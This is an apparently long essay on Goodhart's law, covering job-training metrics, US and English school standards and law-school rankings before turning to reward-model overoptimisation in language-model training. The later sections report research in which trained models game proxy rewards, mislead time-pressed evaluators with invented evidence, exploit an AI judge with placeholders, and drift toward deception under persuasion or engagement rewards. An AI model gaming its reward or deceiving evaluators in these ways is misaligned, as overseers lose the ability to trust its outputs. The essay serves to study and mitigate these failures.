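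Suppose that the quality of training varies between centres with a variance of 1, and that before the reward the employment rate reflects only this quality. The correlation and covariance between the rate and quality are then both 1. With the reward in place, centres also time their reports, which adds a second component to the rate, also with a variance of 1. If skill at timing is unrelated to the quality of training, the correlation falls to 0.71 while the covariance stays at 1. If the centres that time their reports most also tend to train people worst, with a covariance of −0.5 between timing and quality, both figures fall to 0.5. In this example, the covariance falls only when gaming comes at the expense of training.

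The evidence from job training is thin. Sloof and van Praag, who identify the organisation as the job-training programme, describe the result as only "weak support" for distortion. In other settings, an organisation may adopt a measure just when its correlation with the goal happens to be high, and the correlation will then tend to fall even if nobody games the measure. This may also have happened with the monetary aggregates chosen by the central banks Goodhart described. Sloof and van Praag faced this problem when they studied American companies that began paying executives by economic value added, a measure of profit. They compared these companies with similar ones that had not adopted the measure and still found that it was distorted, though they add that it may be better than the available alternatives.

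To end the cycle of gaming and redefinition in job training, Courty and Marschke suggest checking whether people are in work on a random day within a long window. Centres would have to spread their efforts over the whole period. This is a version of the randomisation that Manheim recommends, and tax authorities similarly choose at random which returns to audit.

### How the measures compared with a randomised evaluation

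The Department of Labor also sponsored a randomised evaluation of the programme at 16 of the centres, starting in 1987. A lottery decided which accepted applicants could have the training and which had to wait at least 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used the results in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002) to check whether the people who looked successful on the department's measures had gained the most from the training.

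Even an experiment cannot measure one person's gain, because nobody both receives the training and goes without it. Heckman and his colleagues therefore sorted the participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, recent work and training centre. For each group, they estimated the average gain by comparing people offered the training with those turned away, adjusting for the many who never took it up. They then checked whether the groups with higher wages or employment shortly after the programme had larger gains over 18 and 30 months.

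The measures had essentially no correlation with how much people gained, and in many comparisons the groups that looked better had gained less. Measures taken three months after people left usually did no better than those taken on the day they left. Men's employment at three months was a partial exception because it went with larger gains in earnings, though the evidence for this was only marginal. The 1990 reform probably made the figures harder to manipulate, but these results suggest that it did little to make them better proxies.

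Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, reached the same conclusion by a second method, which matched trainees with untrained people who held the same earnings rank in their own group. They call the findings suggestive for the whole programme, because the 16 centres had volunteered. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, which would hide a modest correlation. The evaluation started several years after the rewards did, so the correlation could have been close to zero from the beginning, and the results do not show that rewards had ruined a good measure.

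The evaluation also suggested that creaming wasted less money than its critics had feared, because gains did not differ much between groups, although picking people with good prospects may have been unfair to the others. Caseworkers at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with poor prospects, the opposite of what the measures encouraged. In *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, however, Barnow and Smith (2004) conclude from a survey of the research that the measures mostly failed to increase what trainees gained, but did encourage creaming and other strategic behaviour.

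### State cut scores and the national test

The Department of Labor had little reason to make the centres' figures look better than they were. American states did have a reason under the No Child Left Behind Act, because each set its own cut score and could move towards full proficiency by 2014 either by teaching pupils more or by lowering that score.

There can be good reasons to lower a standard. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011) argue in *Setting the Standards* that a higher target increases effort only up to a point. If the principal keeps raising it or raises it too far, people may give up or look for unproductive ways to reach it. By that reasoning, a target of 100 per cent proficiency encouraged gaming, and a state that set an attainable cut score may have been acting sensibly.

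Cut scores from different tests cannot be compared directly, so the National Center for Education Statistics converts each state's cut score to an equivalent score on NAEP. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011) describes the method. Suppose a school's pupils sat both tests. If 70 per cent of them met the state's standard, and 70 per cent of the school's estimated NAEP scores were 229 or above, then that school's estimate of the state's cut score is 229. The agency combines the estimates from all the schools in the state's NAEP sample. If the state later makes its standard easier, more pupils will pass while their NAEP scores stay the same, and the NAEP equivalent will fall.

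A state standard's NAEP equivalent can fall even if the standard does not change. Suppose NAEP scores in a state average 220 with a standard deviation of 35, and 60 per cent of pupils pass the state test. The cut score is then equivalent to about 211. If coaching for the state test raises the pass rate to 70 per cent and NAEP scores do not move, the equivalent drops to about 202, and score inflation looks like a lowered standard. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told Education Week in 2009 that most states had not changed their cut scores, and that results were moving faster on one test than on the other. He also said that one can map anything onto NAEP, whether or not it measures the same thing.

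The agency partly addresses both problems. It separates states that changed their tests from states that did not. It also checks how well the mapping reproduces the pass rates of individual schools, and warns against relying on the result alone when the error makes up more than half of the variation between schools.

Among the states that changed their testing between 2005 and 2007, the agency's researchers counted at least 26 cases (each one subject in one grade in one state) in which the standard became easier and 12 in which it became harder. The direction reversed between 2007 and 2009, when the standard rose in 21 of the 34 cases in states that changed their tests and fell in five. The later rises did not make up for the earlier falls, since standards were lower in 2009 than in 2005 in 40 cases and higher in 25. In 2009, 35 of 50 states still set their proficiency standard for fourth-grade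 reading below NAEP's basic level.

Mark Schneider, who had run the agency from 2005 to 2008, thought that many states were lowering the bar because 2014 was approaching. The agency did not make that accusation. In Wyoming, where standards appeared to drop in both subjects and both grades, an official explained that the state had replaced its test. The official said the old test had set a high standard and carried no consequences for schools, and that panels of teachers had helped to base the new one on what pupils in each grade should be able to do. That explanation is reasonable, but it also implies that the state chose an easier standard once the results had consequences.

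Montana's standards appeared to rise, though its officials had not intended to raise them. They guessed that testing more grades and giving teachers more training had had an indirect effect. This suggests that some of the apparent falls elsewhere may also have been unintended.

After 2010 most states adopted the Common Core, a shared set of standards for reading and mathematics, and many brought in harder tests to match. In New York the share of pupils rated proficient in English fell from 55 per cent in 2012 to 31 per cent in 2013. By then the federal government was releasing states from the 2014 deadline and had offered grants that favoured states with more demanding standards. States therefore tightened their standards when they had less to lose by doing so. This fits Schneider's suspicion about the earlier period, although many educators sincerely wanted a harder test.

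### Lower standards after the pandemic

Several states have made proficiency easier to reach. New York set new cut scores in 2023 for tests based on revised teaching standards. The Times Union, an Albany newspaper, reported that a leader of the committee that advised on scoring called pupils' lower results in 2022 a "new normal" that should serve as the baseline. Critics replied that this would hide what children had lost during the pandemic. The share of pupils counted as proficient in mathematics rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, but the state warned that the figures were not comparable.

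In 2024, Wisconsin's education department lowered its cut scores and renamed the levels, changing "basic" to "approaching" the standard. The share of pupils who met the standard rose from about two-fifths to about half. Jill Underly, the state superintendent, argued that the old cut scores followed NAEP, whose proficient level is well above ordinary work for the grade, and that teachers had helped to set the new ones. Her argument has some support from the federal agency that runs NAEP, which cautions that NAEP's levels are not necessarily more valid than a state's and that states need not copy them.

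Governor Tony Evers, who was state superintendent when Wisconsin tied its standards to NAEP in 2012, criticised how the department later loosened them. But he vetoed a 2025 bill to restore the link, saying the decision belonged to the superintendent.

In 2024 the commission that sets Oklahoma's cut scores lowered them, and the state published the results without making the change clear. Third-grade reading proficiency appeared to rise from 29 to 51 per cent, until reporters and school officials explained that the cut scores had changed. The commission returned to a stricter standard in 2025.

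Illinois was more open about the change. Its state board approved new cut scores in August 2025 and said in advance that more students would count as proficient in English and mathematics. Proficiency then rose from about 41 to 52 per cent in English and from about 28 to 38 per cent in mathematics. Tony Sanders, the state superintendent, argued that the old standards were among the strictest in the country and had labelled as failing many students who went on to do well at college. Critics answered that the new standards would lead parents to believe their children were on track when they were not.

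Anyone with the records could test Sanders's claim. If students who scored between the new cut score and the old one mostly pass their first college courses, the old standard was too strict for the purpose he describes. If many of them need remedial classes, that would support the critics. His argument is also easier to believe because the board did not lower every standard. In science, the new cut score reduced the share of proficient pupils from about 53 to 45 per cent.

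### School tables in England

The government in England has revised its measure of secondary schools many times, and schools have visibly responded each time. It began publishing tables of results in 1992. For many years the headline figure was the share of pupils who gained at least five grades of C or better in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16.

Ministers gave vocational courses GCSE equivalents so that they would have the same standing as academic ones. An intermediate vocational course in computing counted as four GCSEs, so a pupil who passed it needed only one more good grade to count as a success. The education department later reported that entries for such equivalents had grown from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. Some of that growth was intended, since the courses suited pupils who disliked academic work. But the equivalents also gave schools a strong reason to choose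 these courses for pupils they did not suit.

The government first changed the measure in the 2006 tables, introducing a headline figure that required the five good grades to include English and mathematics. The other three could still come from any qualification that counted in the tables. In 2011 the economist Alison Wolf reviewed vocational education for the government. She found that many low-level vocational qualifications had little or no value in the labour market, and that the tables gave schools an incentive to enter pupils for them. Ministers then announced that from 2014 only 125 of more than 3,000 vocational qualifications would count. Each would be worth one GCSE, whatever its size, and no more than two would count per pupil.

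The share of pupils who reached the headline standard fell from about 59 per cent in 2013 to about 53 per cent in 2014. Part of the drop came from another new rule, which counted only a pupil's first attempt at an exam in the main academic subjects. This discouraged schools from entering pupils early and repeatedly.

A pass mark still encouraged schools to concentrate on pupils near it, as Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago. From 2016, England's main measure was therefore Progress 8, which gives credit for every grade. It adds up a pupil's points in eight subjects, counting English and mathematics twice, subtracts the average total for pupils who had similar results at age 11, and divides the difference by ten. If a pupil has 52 points and similar pupils average 50, the pupil's progress score is 0.2. The school's score is the average over its pupils. Raising a pupil from a B to an A now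 helps the school as much as raising another from a D to a C.

Three of the eight subjects can be any approved courses. Some schools used one of these places for the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in using word processors, spreadsheets and similar software, which could be taught in a few days but counted as much as a two-year GCSE. If it filled an empty place with the equivalent of an A, worth 7 points, it added 0.7 to the pupil's score, when most schools' averages lay within half a point of zero. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, several times as many as two years earlier. Its value in the school tables explains the increase better than any change in pupils' interests or in the certificate itself. The department later removed it from the tables.

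A pupil who stopped attending and sat no exams could also lower a small school's average noticeably, which gave the school a reason to remove such pupils before they counted. From 2018 the department limited how far one very low score could pull down the average. In late 2025 the government proposed rearranging the groups of subjects again, this time to make more room for creative and vocational ones.

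When a qualification's value in the tables changed, English schools usually responded within two or three years, and in that specific qualification. This is good evidence that the tables influenced their choices. It is weaker evidence of an effect on learning, since pupils who took the computing certificate might otherwise have spent those few days on something no more useful.

### Law schools and their rank

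A measure can also replace the goal while its rules stay the same. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this in American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Their article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) draws on well over a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and teachers, as well as school visits and published records. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) extends the research.

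U.S. News combines measures such as law schools' reputation among academics and lawyers, students' entrance test scores and graduates' employment into one number. To improve it, some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which for years did not count towards the number, and some hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods around the date of the employment count. In 2009 U.S. News began to include part-time students, which closed the first loophole.

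Espeland and Sauder also describe changes in how schools operated, beyond the figures they reported. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Careers staff spent less time advising students and more time tracking down graduates to record their jobs, much as the caseworkers rang former trainees in week 13. Administrators came to treat a rise in rank as an improvement in the school and a fall as a failure that somebody should answer for, even when schools next to each other in the ranking differed very little.

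This is evidence of substitution, but the interviews cannot fully separate it from self-interest. A dean may know that rank is a poor measure of legal education and still pursue it, because applicants, donors and employers take rank into account and a fall does damage. Espeland and Sauder describe this effect of rankings as a self-fulfilling prophecy. An academic asked to rate the reputation of a distant law school may know little about it except its rank, and so give a rating that helps confirm that rank.

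Several publications rank business schools, with different methods and results, and Sauder and Espeland found that any one ranking influenced those schools less than U.S. News influenced law schools. Laboratory experiments on surrogation likewise found less of it when people had several measures. In November 2022, Yale, Harvard and several other law schools said they would stop supplying data to U.S. News. The magazine then gave more weight to employment and bar examination results and less to reputation and entrance scores. It continued to rank the schools that had withdrawn, using public information.

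### Telling a repair from a loosening

Whoever changes a measure can usually show the effect by applying the old and new rules to the same results. If 40 per cent of last year's pupils pass under the old cut score and 52 per cent pass under the new one, the rule change accounts for 12 percentage points, and any further rise next year needs another explanation. The calculation is easy when the test stays the same. When the test changes too, a sample of pupils can sit both versions. If a body declines to publish such a comparison, people may suspect its motives more than they should.

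The comparison shows the size of a change but not whether it was justified. To judge that, it helps to know whether anyone had described the fault before the new rule appeared. The Department of Labor had found trainees still listed years after they had left, and Wolf had described worthless qualifications in detail. A complaint that a standard is too strict is harder to check this way, since people can make it about any standard that many pupils fail. The complaint is more convincing if critics can point to pupils who failed the standard and later did well.

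Who looks better after a measure is redefined is also a clue to why it was changed. England's ministers accepted a fall in their own headline figure in 2014, so they probably weren't trying to look better, although a new government can blame the previous one for inflated figures. Wisconsin's education department and its schools both looked better after the 2024 change. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a department might tighten a standard so that it can claim progress from a low base a few years later.

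A measure revised in good faith can still fail, so the results of a revision need a separate check. Indiana revised its formula for funding public colleges in 2026, and the effects are not yet known. Earlier versions apparently led the state's universities to tighten admissions. Enrolment records could show within a year or two whether the new formula has changed this. Any effect on students who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will not normally show before 2030. Until such evidence is available, researchers can assess only whether the new rules remove an incentive that the old ones created.

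Documents are least useful for establishing why a measure was changed. Courty and Marschke interpret the job-training reforms as a department learning from experience, but acknowledge that politics, lobbying or chance could have produced the same changes. They found no evidence for these alternatives in the changes they studied. Yet they mention in a note that firms selling classroom training had lobbied for the removal of the cost measure, which discouraged centres from buying their relatively expensive courses. The official notice gives only the discouragement of useful training as the reason for the change. The measure may have had that effect and also hurt the firms' business.

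Officials who lower a standard to look better seldom record that motive, and many probably believe the reasons they give. Comparing many states can reveal somewhat more about motives than reading one state's records. If the states closest to missing their targets lowered their cut scores most, and did so shortly before sanctions were due, pressure would explain the changes better than a general change in views about what children should know. Even then, the comparison would not show why a particular state's committee voted as it did.

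## Training experiments with reward models

Documents record how officials changed a measure, but nobody can rerun a school year under the old rules. Researchers can do something close to that with a language model by training the same model twice, changing only the reward, and keeping every answer it writes. In some experiments, they can also score each answer on a stand-in for the goal.

### From comparisons to a score

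A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The usual link between its scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not directly comparable.

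The formula does not include a rater's reason for choosing an answer. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally correct answers 73 per cent of the time. The best fit then scores the longer answer one point higher, and a model can gain that point by adding words.

When a developer uses the score to pick the best of n answers, which is called best-of-n sampling, the model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the model, called the policy in this setting, and usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

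reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To calculate it, one takes the answers the trained model gives, works out how many times likelier each has become, and averages the logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 0.2 for the better of two answers and 3.6 for the best of 100.

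### What raters reward besides quality

Raters in a hurry tend to approve flawed answers that sound confident, agree with them or run long, according to earlier research cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds politeness and neat formatting to the list. A reward model learns to reward these features because they often accompany good answers, but they are easier to produce than good answers. Agreement with the user has become the best known of them since 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people.

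Length is the easiest to study because anyone can count it. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on three sets of comparisons. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared those within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on closeness to a target length. The win rates in the table show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

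| Source of comparisons | Mean length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, general questions | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes, technical questions | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Artificial comparisons, chat | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The technical answers were already near the maximum length, so training could not raise their reward as much by lengthening them.

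The models trained only for length did about as well as those trained on learned rewards. This may be partly because the judges, language models imitating human raters, also favoured long answers. But that preference cannot fully explain the result, because the longest answers did not win most often. When the chat model was trained for length without a KL penalty, its answers grew to 163 tokens and won only 51 per cent of the time. With the penalty, they averaged 98 tokens and won 64 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description. Training for length therefore brought some real improvement, and the learned rewards seem to have added little to it.

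The researchers also tried to remove the preference for length from the reward model. For general questions, they balanced the comparisons so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This removed the link between reward and length, but the model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, because most of its predictive ability had come from length. Adding artificial comparisons to the training data worked better, roughly halving the correlation between reward and length, from 0.72 to 0.35, without lowering accuracy.

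### Overoptimisation curves

Most later research builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which used models that are now very old. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, examined how far a proxy reward can be optimized before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

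The gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. The stage after the peak is called overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to zero for the starting model, the curves closely followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later curves downward. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so the values for one method do not apply to the other.

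Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. Choosing the best of four answers gives a d of 0.8 and a gold reward of 0.64. Choosing the best of 16 raises the gold reward to 0.90. The gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 10,000 answers, d is about 2.87 and the gold reward has fallen to 0.81, lower than with 16. If a better reward model halved β, the peak gold reward would double to 2.0, but reaching it would take about 24 million answers.

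Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the gold reward well for up to 60,000 answers, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a difference, but going through the same ones four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

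If the proxy's errors had been independent of the goal and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising, as in the earlier example of a school choosing the top scorer. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Training produces answers unlike those in the comparisons, and the proxy scores them inaccurately. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

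The main limit of this design is that the gold reward is itself a model. It was trained on human comparisons, including any bias they contained toward long or confident answers, and was built in the same way as the proxies. An answer that both models overrate counts as a success. The curves therefore show where the proxy and gold scores diverge, but the answers may have stopped improving for people well before that. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people actually want, but did not measure it.

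### How the number of comparisons changes the curve

The 2022 formulas take the reward model as given. Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons behind it but found no tidy rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest gain in gold reward grows roughly as

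√(the smaller of log M and K)

Part of their proof is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. Someone relying on those comparisons can therefore expect to do no better than picking the best of the 2M answers, and the best of many draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. In the school example, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raised the winner's expected score by only 50%.

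The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose in line with √log M. Growth proportional to log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy it was unclear from the data which of the two fitted better. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Under either logarithmic rule, the returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase in comparisons would have raised it by only 40 per cent.

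A developer should therefore raise the limit on KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons rather than keep it fixed. In best-of-n sampling, doubling the comparisons justifies choosing from at most about twice as many answers. The formula describes the best attainable gain, so it levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, and it does not predict the damage from optimizing too far.

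Aouad and colleagues chose among answers that a fixed model had already written, or reweighted those answers to imitate reinforcement learning, without updating a policy. They added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the result may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. Their labels, like those in 2022, came from a gold model rather than from people.

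### Convincing the raters

Wen and colleagues used human evaluators on two tasks where the right answer was known. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a short program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each one. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

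The first task used two reward models, one trained on the judgments of evaluators who had no time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. In the programming task, the reward came from tests rather than a learned model. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

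| Training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but people accepted more wrong answers. The comparison of wrong answers covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the proxy rewards and not from reinforcement learning as such.

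The answers suggest how this happened. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Nobody had to teach the model to deceive, because a wrong answer receives a higher reward when its flaw is harder to see, and training makes such answers more frequent.

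This is a more serious problem than long answers, because human approval was rising too. A developer who audited the model by human approval would have concluded that it had improved. A technique that looks for signs of a flawed answer in a model's internal activity did no better than guessing here, though it had been almost perfect at detecting flaws that researchers planted in another model.

Three minutes is too short to check a long passage properly, and readers would presumably have caught more errors with an hour. But more careful labels alone did not solve the problem, because the reward model trained on untimed judgements raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted as much as the one trained on quick votes did. Both policies were small models from 2023 or earlier. Stronger models can answer more questions like these correctly without bluffing, but developers also give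 them harder questions.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a cruder proxy to train an eight-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-written reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. During training, this proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero.

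The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model had mostly stopped giving answers in the required form. Before training, it gave such answers to 90 per cent of 320 test questions and got 50 per cent of all questions right. Afterwards it answered 11 per cent and got 7 per cent right. Wrong answers fell from 40 per cent of all questions to about 4 per cent. Because the true reward treats a missing answer as neutral, the drop in wrong answers offset most of the drop in right ones, and the average reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03.

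Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and prove that a model loses nothing under their proxy by never committing to an answer. Their evidence does not show that the abstention was strategic, however. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Because the proxy rewarded more words than would fit, responses grew until they hit the limit, which probably cut off many of the final answers. Sahoo and Shenk accept that they would need to test the trained model under a higher limit to tell whether it had learned to evade or was being cut off. They also ran the training only once. In either case, rewarding length led to fewer answers, but only learned evasion would carry over to a setting with a higher limit.

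They had also designed a score to warn of this kind of failure. The score depended mostly on length, so training pushed it to its maximum along with the proxy, and it stopped distinguishing good answers from bad. An audit measure must not be rewarded, and what it counts must be independent of the target.

### Citations, reviews and engagement as rewards

Measures that distorted research assessment are now used to train models. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a reviewing model trained with a reward based on later citations of the paper under review. It predicted long-term impact better than models that imitated human reviewers, and most of the improvement disappeared without the citation reward. But impact was also measured by citations, so the result shows only that the model learned to predict citations. The researchers acknowledge that citations are a noisy proxy for scientific value. If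 editors relied on such a model, authors would have a reason to write whatever raised its prediction, much as Italian professors had a reason to cite themselves.

*AlphaResearch* (2025) instead trains its reward model on peer reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2024. The model sorted ideas from 2025 into good and bad with 72 per cent accuracy, and the system uses it to filter ideas produced by a language model. If three in ten of those ideas are good and the filter is right 72 per cent of the time for both good and bad ideas, about half of the ideas it passes will be good, which is a useful improvement. However, the accuracy was measured on ideas that people had submitted to a conference. It may be lower for generated ideas, especially if the system generates many and keeps only those with the highest scores.

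*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a third system for producing research ideas, in which the model being trained gamed its reward. A language model acted as judge and decided whether each generated idea matched the summary of a real paper, which the judge could see. The model in training began to leave placeholders in its ideas, and the judge tended to fill the gaps from the summary. The researchers found many such tricks by reading outputs during training. They made each change after discovering a particular fault, rewriting the judge's instructions several times and having several models deliberate over the verdict.

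Rewarding models for an audience's reaction has made their behaviour worse. In experiments reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and small gains in approval came with sharp rises in deception and disinformation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect when the only reward was how far a listener's beliefs moved. Under that reward, an invented fact scores as well as a sound argument if both move the listener equally.

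*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but these platforms may also attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safeguards, and a few notorious cases are not enough to separate these causes.

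### How well the remedies work

Most developers already use a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it had a similar effect to stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for general questions, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but judges preferred it to the standard model's answer only 45 per cent of the time. However, their chat models that were rewarded only for length did much better with a penalty than without one. A penalty seems to be much better at keeping text sensible than at making the reward more accurate.

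It can also fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and still be no more useful. Suppose the starting model produces one nonsensical answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, because 999 answers in every thousand are unchanged. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than about 0.16 at that KL divergence.

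The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested do not seem to have this weakness. Scores looked roughly normal when the smaller model rated random sequences of tokens and when the larger one rated text written by a language model. A search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains, and these came from text so improbable that using it one time in a hundred would produce a KL divergence of about 13. But only two models were tested, both small, and light-tailed scores do not quite prove that the errors are light-tailed. A simple precaution is to cap the reward. England's education department took a similar step when it limited how far one pupil's very low score could lower a school's average.

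*Early stopping.* In the invented example with a peak at 150 answers, stopping at 16 gives up a tenth of the possible gain, while going on to 10,000 loses almost a fifth. Stopping somewhat too soon therefore loses little of the gain. The proxy reward does not show where the peak is, so a developer needs an audit measure or a formula fitted to similar models. Neither helps if the audit has the same faults as the proxy. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval was higher after training, so a developer watching approval would have seen no reason to stop.

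A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model will score poorly with the others. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies whose titles state their results. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect a partial effect, because an ensemble reduces the random errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same comparisons all learn the raters' preference for long answers.

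*Fresh labels.* When training has moved the policy away from the answers in the original comparisons, the developer can ask raters to compare its new answers and fit a new reward model. This is a repair in the same sense as the Department of Labor's new rules for job training, since it follows the agent to wherever it has found a weakness. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with fresh labels for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold reward under reinforcement learning should rise by

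β × d × log k

With a β of 0.25, a d of 10 and four stages, the extra gain is about 3.5. If α is 1, a single stage would give 4.2, so the extra gain nearly doubles the total. They did not test this. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise relabelling more often would increase the gain without limit.

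Relabelling also corrects only the errors that raters can see. If new answers are more likely to mislead them, the new labels will contain the raters' mistakes, and the next reward model will learn those mistakes. Each reward model has its own scale, so the developer cannot judge progress by comparing this month's scores with last month's. The old and new reward models have to score the same answers, just as pupils have to sit both versions of a changed test.

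*Rubrics.* A developer can list what a good answer must contain and reward each item, instead of asking which answer is better. This makes the target explicit, but it also trains the policy to supply exactly what is listed. The three features in the legal experiment were in effect a bad rubric, because each was easy to count and none required a correct answer. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a reward for correctness, counting only citations that appear in a case database, and asking for the answer first, but they have not tried any of these. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where a policy can exploit the grader's blind spots.

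Better evidence supports rewarding both a result and the way it is achieved. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* combined such a reward with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model. The trained models behaved better and were more persuasive, even when they were small. They apparently did not have to be less persuasive to be honest, but because the three changes were made together, it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

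### Wider misbehaviour after learning to game a reward

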